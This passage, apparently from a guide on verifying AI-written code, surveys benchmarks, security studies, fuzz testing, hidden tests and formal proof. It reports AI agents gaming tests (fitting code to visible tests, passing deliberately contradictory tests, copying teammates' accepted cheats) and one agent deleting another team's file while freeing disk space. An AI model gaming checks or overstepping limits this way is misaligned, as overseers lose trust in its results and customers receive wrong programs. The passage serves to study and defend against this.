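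OpenAI says many of these faults arise because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. A team that reuses its old tests to judge new AI-written code can have the same problem.

### Asking whether a maintainer would accept the code

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests with project maintainers' decisions on whether to merge AI-written changes into the main code. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. Maintainers also consider more than test results and can refuse a change that works, so half is not an estimate of how many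 changes were wrong.

The coding company Cognition built its benchmark FrontierCode around whether a maintainer would accept a code change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says the first version grades correctness, style, the quality of the agent's own tests, adherence to the project's standards, and whether the change stays within its scope. Some criteria must be met for acceptance, while others count towards a weighted score. By Cognition's figures, FrontierCode produces 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the next version combines hidden tests with criteria written by the project's maintainers.

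FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, still grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In Anthropic's comparison a month later, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. That leaves far more room for progress than the older benchmarks do, but some of the lost score may come from working code that a maintainer would want rewritten. Teams that adopt such criteria should report failures on them separately from functional errors. The scope check is especially useful because it covers features nobody asked for, which tests of requested behaviour rarely find.

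### Properties that no test expresses

Security is a clear example of a property that functional tests overlook. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing known weaknesses. The systems produced 1,030 programs that parsed correctly and passed the available functional checks, including any tests that came with the task. The researchers then applied a security scanner and a scoring rule that looks for risky combinations, such as outside input reaching a dangerous command. These flagged 252 of the programs, and manual review confirmed a weakness in 170 of those.

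In 82 of the 170, the agent left out a defence that the task required. In 52, it added a new weakness, often in a configuration file. In the other 36, it added a defence that an attacker could get around. In one task, the agent had to repair code that passed outside input to a system command. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

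The figure of 170 is not a reliable guide to the rate other teams would see, because the researchers deliberately looked for more examples of particular failures after the first 50 tasks, and because they used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They also reviewed only programs that the tools had flagged, so they may have missed weaknesses in the rest. The study does show that code can pass its functional checks and still be open to attack in ordinary ways.

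Several systems assigned a second agent to review the code, but in the confirmed cases it rarely pointed out the weakness. One planning agent, for example, listed the steps for reading a file and formatting the reply but forgot to restrict which folders users could read. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent checked that every step was there. Comparing several programs would not have helped much either. In 107 of the 170 cases, at least three of the seven systems produced the same type of weakness on the same task. All seven used the same model and nearly the same prompts, so Bai and colleagues can't tell whether the model or the prompts caused the agreement.

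The remedy is to write down the missing property and check it directly. The security tests described earlier do this for particular attacks. Scanners cover more code, but a person has to review their warnings. About a third of the flagged programs had no relevant weakness, so a gate that relied on scanners alone would have rejected 82 acceptable programs.

A fuzz testing tool feeds a program many random or randomly altered inputs and checks only for crashes and hangs (runs that don't finish in a reasonable time), so it needs no expected results. Shafique and colleagues fuzz-tested both the agents' utilities and the human-written originals. They had forbidden the agents to use fuzz testing during development, so it remained an independent check.

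| | Crashes | Hangs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written versions | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Agents' versions | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The agents' programs did well here. Both of their crashes came from older libraries that the human-written versions also used. But one hang came from the agents' own code. Their version of `ptx`, which indexes the words in a text, took more than ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file without line breaks because its running time grew with the square of the file's size. The agents had instructions to avoid needlessly slow methods, but instructions can't check the finished code as a test can.

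The agents' versions also avoided some crashes by doing less. The original `dash`, a command shell, crashes on an unusual nested construct that the agents' version rejects as a syntax error. Their file-transfer program avoids another crash by treating text as plain bytes, but it silently discards accented letters typed at its prompt. Both count as improvements in fuzz testing. A program that rejected every input would never crash, so a low failure count means little without functional tests that show the program works.

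### Code written to fit the tests

A model can also use the tests as a guide to what the checker wants. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, studied whether an instruction prevents this. They gave five models 148 hard Python tasks from BigCodeBench. One prompt contained only the description, while others added half of the tests or all of them. A further version included all the tests but told the model that it must not use them to write the code. The table gives the share of tasks solved with one attempt:

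| Model | No tests | Half the tests | All tests | All tests, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 42.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 41.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 39.5% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 29.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 37.8% |

Forbidding the models to use the tests barely changed their scores, and four of the five did slightly better with the ban. The ban did change their code. Phi-4's programs, for instance, looked more like the ones it wrote without tests but passed just as often.

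Higher scores alone don't prove that the models wrote code that works only on the tests, because the descriptions were short and tests can legitimately supply missing details. When the models saw half the tests, their programs still had to pass the hidden half, so the gain of 12 to 19 points must include real improvements. Seeing the remaining tests added another 8 to 12 points. Some of that may come from fitting code to the tests, but no hidden tests remained to check this. The models are also small, so the study is better evidence against relying on a written ban than of how often models fit code to tests.

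*ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), removes this ambiguity by changing the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks to contradict the task descriptions. In the shop's case, the request would call for [1,3,4] while the test expected [1,3,5]. An agent that follows the request fails, so any pass means that the agent put the test above the request. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks. A pass doesn't prove bad faith, because an agent might sincerely take the test for the more reliable instruction, but in a product the customer gets the wrong program either way.

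GPT-5 is no longer current, and the rates now differ widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds the rates for the Claude models and Grok.

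| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures cover more than code that only fits its tests, because Gray Swan also counts agents that reach their goal by crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, which many everyday tasks may not. The ranking is still useful for choosing a model, but even a low rate matters to a team that runs thousands of tasks.

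The rate also depends on what agents are told and what they see their teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although they had rarely done so alone. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. A team whose agents share their work should therefore keep rejected cheats out of the shared record.

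### Tests that the agent cannot see or edit

Adding visible tests is a weak defence against code written to fit the tests, because the agent can fit the new ones too. The false-pass rate for such code can be close to 100% however many visible tests there are. Hidden tests work better. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests lowered the pass rate to almost zero. The benchmark's design nearly guarantees this drop, since an agent can hardly match a wrong expected result that it has never seen, but the same reasoning applies to real acceptance checks. In the security experiments described earlier, only the hidden tests exposed the wrong programs that had passed the visible ones.

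Hidden tests become less useful as the agent learns about them. If the gate returns the failed input and its expected result, that test is no longer hidden. Returning only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit per attempt, but over hundreds of attempts an agent can still use this to fit its code to the tests. It is better to use the hidden set rarely and replace any test whose details the agent has received.

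Hiding the tests also takes away information that may help an agent that isn't cheating. A compromise is to let the agent read some tests but not change them. In *ImpossibleBench*, read-only access reduced cheating for some models but was less effective than hiding the tests. Read-only access stops an agent from weakening a test, but the agent can still write code that satisfies only that test. The customer-readable tables proposed in *Tests as data* therefore need both a read-only file of examples for the agent and a few more examples that it can't see.

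Agents also need a way to stop without cheating. When *ImpossibleBench* let agents report a problem and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on another set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%. For a gate, this means treating "the test contradicts the request" as a valid result and sending it to a person instead of asking the agent to fix it.

Human reviewers can notice faults that no test anticipated, as METR's maintainers and the builders of the Linux kernel did, but they don't reliably detect cheating. Efroni (2026) designed the tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* so that software can recognise a cheat automatically, because both human inspection and judgements by models can be wrong. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the tasks the agents had flagged, even though both had the tests and the reference solution.

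AI reviewers report faults that don't exist and miss ones that do. In Shafique and colleagues' study, one audit of `grep`, a search tool, wrongly reported that the program should refuse a negative limit on the number of matches. The coding agent made the change, and the next audit had to reverse it. A missing option went undetected through four audits. The researchers advise checking an agent's claim that a feature is finished. Human reviewers probably achieve most by comparing the tests with the requirement and trying the program on real work.

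### Formal proof

A proof doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right input. The programmer states a property in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms that each step of the argument follows. Here is a version of the duplicates function in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs:

```lean
def dropRepeated (xs : List Nat) : List Nat :=
  xs.filter (fun x => xs.count x == 1)

theorem occurs_once (xs : List Nat) (x : Nat)
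    (h : x ∈ dropRepeated xs) : xs.count x = 1 := by
  simp [dropRepeated] at h
  exact h.2
```

The first two lines define the function. The theorem states that any number `x` in the result occurs exactly once in the input `xs`, and the last two lines prove it. The proof covers every list of natural numbers, so no test could find an exception. The checker doesn't use examples, so an agent can't satisfy it by fitting them.

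Like the first loop of the earlier postcondition, the theorem still allows a function that always returns an empty list. The shop would need more theorems about which numbers must stay and in what order. The proof also covers only the Lean function. To rely on it for a Python program, someone would have to show that the program behaves like the Lean function.

Until recently, proofs of real software were rare because they took so much work. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude produced computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs in some of the libraries and had to fix them before the proofs could succeed.

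Each proof holds only within a stated range. Claude proved that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. That proof replaces more tests than anyone could run, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or errors that appear only when several parts of a program run at once.

A program with no memory errors can still fail to do what its users want. A proof that memory errors are absent would have excluded several of the crashes in the human-written Linux utilities, but it would not have found the ignored options in `less`, the slow indexing in `ptx`, or a command that runs whatever an attacker types. Each of those needs its own formal statement, and an agent that chooses both the statement and the proof may choose a statement that is easy to prove. A correct proof is also possible for either reading of the duplicates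 request, so someone who knows the requirement should settle the statement first.
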